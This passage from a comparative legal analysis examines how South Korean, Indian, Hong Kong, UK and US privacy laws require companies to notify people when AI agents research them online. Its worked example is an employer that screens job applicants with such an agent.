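Article 20 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act covers the same situation as Article 14 of the GDPR. If the data subject asks, a company that got her information from someone else must immediately tell her the source, the purpose of the processing, and that she can have the processing stopped or withdraw her consent. The English text is in Prighter's *Notification of Sources of Personal Information Collected from Other Than Data Subjects*.

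According to Prighter's *Matters Subject to Notification, such as Sources of Personal Information Collected*, a company must notify people without being asked if it processes data about at least a million people, or sensitive data or official identifiers, such as passport numbers, about at least 50,000. It has three months to send the notice, for instance by e-mail or text message, and must keep a record of when and how it did so until it destroys the data. It need not notify people if the data contain no contact details.

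The duty to tell people without being asked covers only data that someone else passed on with the person's consent. As worded, it probably does not cover web pages that an agent reads. People therefore receive notice of transfers they have already agreed to, but probably not of research they don't know about. This makes the rule a less sensible compromise between Article 14 and the American approach than it first appears.

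Another reason the sales firm in case C would not have to notify people unprompted is that it holds only 50,000 names. The threshold is a million because job titles are not sensitive data.

Large handlers also have to tell people how they use and share data, at least once a year according to Prighter's *Notification of Details of Use and Provision of Personal Information*. A yearly message could mention web research, but an applicant might read it months after the company had filled the job.

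Answering on request costs almost nothing, spares people dozens of messages about trivial entries, and saves the company from having to search for addresses. But like an access request under the GDPR, it works only if the person knows whom to ask.

Article 20 also has an exemption that the GDPR's Article 14 lacks. A company may refuse to answer if answering would probably endanger somebody else's life or body, or unfairly damage their property or other interests, provided that this harm clearly outweighs the data subject's rights. If a violent man asked an agent provider whether anyone had looked him up, the provider could refuse to tell him that the woman who fled from him had done so. The provider would still have to recognize the danger, but it could consider each request individually instead of deciding in advance about millions of searches.

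### India and Hong Kong

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 does not apply to personal data that a person has made public herself, or that someone else has published under a legal duty. The Act's example is a woman who shares personal data on social media while blogging her views. In November 2025, the government issued the rules that put the Act into effect and gave companies 18 months before the main duties apply.

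The exemption depends on who published each fact. In case B, an applicant's own profile on a professional network is exempt, but a conference program that lists her talk and a former colleague's post about her are not, because others published them. An employer relying on the exemption would need to record who published each page.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers the agent's conclusions. If an agent uses an applicant's posted career history to estimate how long she would stay in her next job, she has not published that estimate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes seven states of information, including collected, inferred and remembered, and treats the legal basis as a new question in each. On that approach, an inference from exempt posts may not itself be exempt.

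For data outside the exemption, Indian law is stricter than the GDPR because it has no general ground like legitimate interests. A company therefore usually needs the person's consent and must give notice when it asks for it. This means the applicant learns about the research in advance, but if the data are exempt, the company doesn't have to tell her at all. The GDPR allows the research without consent, but Article 14 requires the company to tell her whether or not the data would be exempt in India.

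Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published guidance on agentic AI on August 25, 2026. According to an article by the law firm Bird & Bird in Conventus Law (2026), an organization that decides how much authority and access an agent has will probably remain responsible for the data, even if it gives the agent few instructions. The article advises checking whether a person sets the limits of an agent's web searches in advance or the agent decides them itself. Organizations should also say in their privacy notices that they use agents to process personal data, and explain how.

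In Hong Kong, a company must inform people individually when it collects data from them, but the law has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 14, which covers data obtained from other sources. An applicant could therefore read about the agent in the statement that comes with the application form, while a bystander would have to find the company's privacy policy.

Hong Kong makes an exception for marketing. A company that wants to use someone's data to sell to them must first tell them and get their consent, even if it collected the data from another source. The sales firm in case C would therefore have to contact everyone before its first offer, much as Article 14 requires.

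### Case B under three laws

Suppose again that the employer researches 200 applicants on March 1, 2027, and rejects 180 of them on April 12. The table covers one of the 180 and assumes that the agent's page about her contributed to the rejection. The American rules appear twice because the outcome depends on whether the page is a consumer report.

| When | United Kingdom | United States, page is a consumer report | United States, page is not one | South Korea |
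|---|---|---|---|---|
| When she applies | How the company will use her CV | A separate disclosure about the report, with a request for permission | Nothing under federal law; some states require the employer to mention AI | Usually what the company collects and why |
| After the search | By April 1, a notice with the purpose, the sources and the types of data, including conclusions | Nothing | Nothing | The source and purpose, if she asks |
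| Before the rejection | Nothing more | A copy of the page and a summary of her rights, around April 5 | Nothing | Nothing more |
| After the rejection | A copy of the page within a month, if she asks | A notice that names the agency behind the report | Nothing under federal law | A copy of her data, if she asks |

Suppose the agent has wrongly attributed to her the bankruptcy of someone with the same name. In the UK, the notice on April 1 might alert her, because it would mention financial history and a court website. If she guessed the problem, she could write back at once and say that she has never been bankrupt. But if she asked for the page that day, the company would have until about May 1 to send it, nearly three weeks after it rejected her.

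In the United States, if the page were a consumer report, the applicant would see the bankruptcy entry a week before the decision and could dispute it with the agency. Otherwise, she would get an ordinary rejection. In South Korea, she would have to suspect that the company had searched the web before she could ask about it, since nothing in the rejection would prompt her to.
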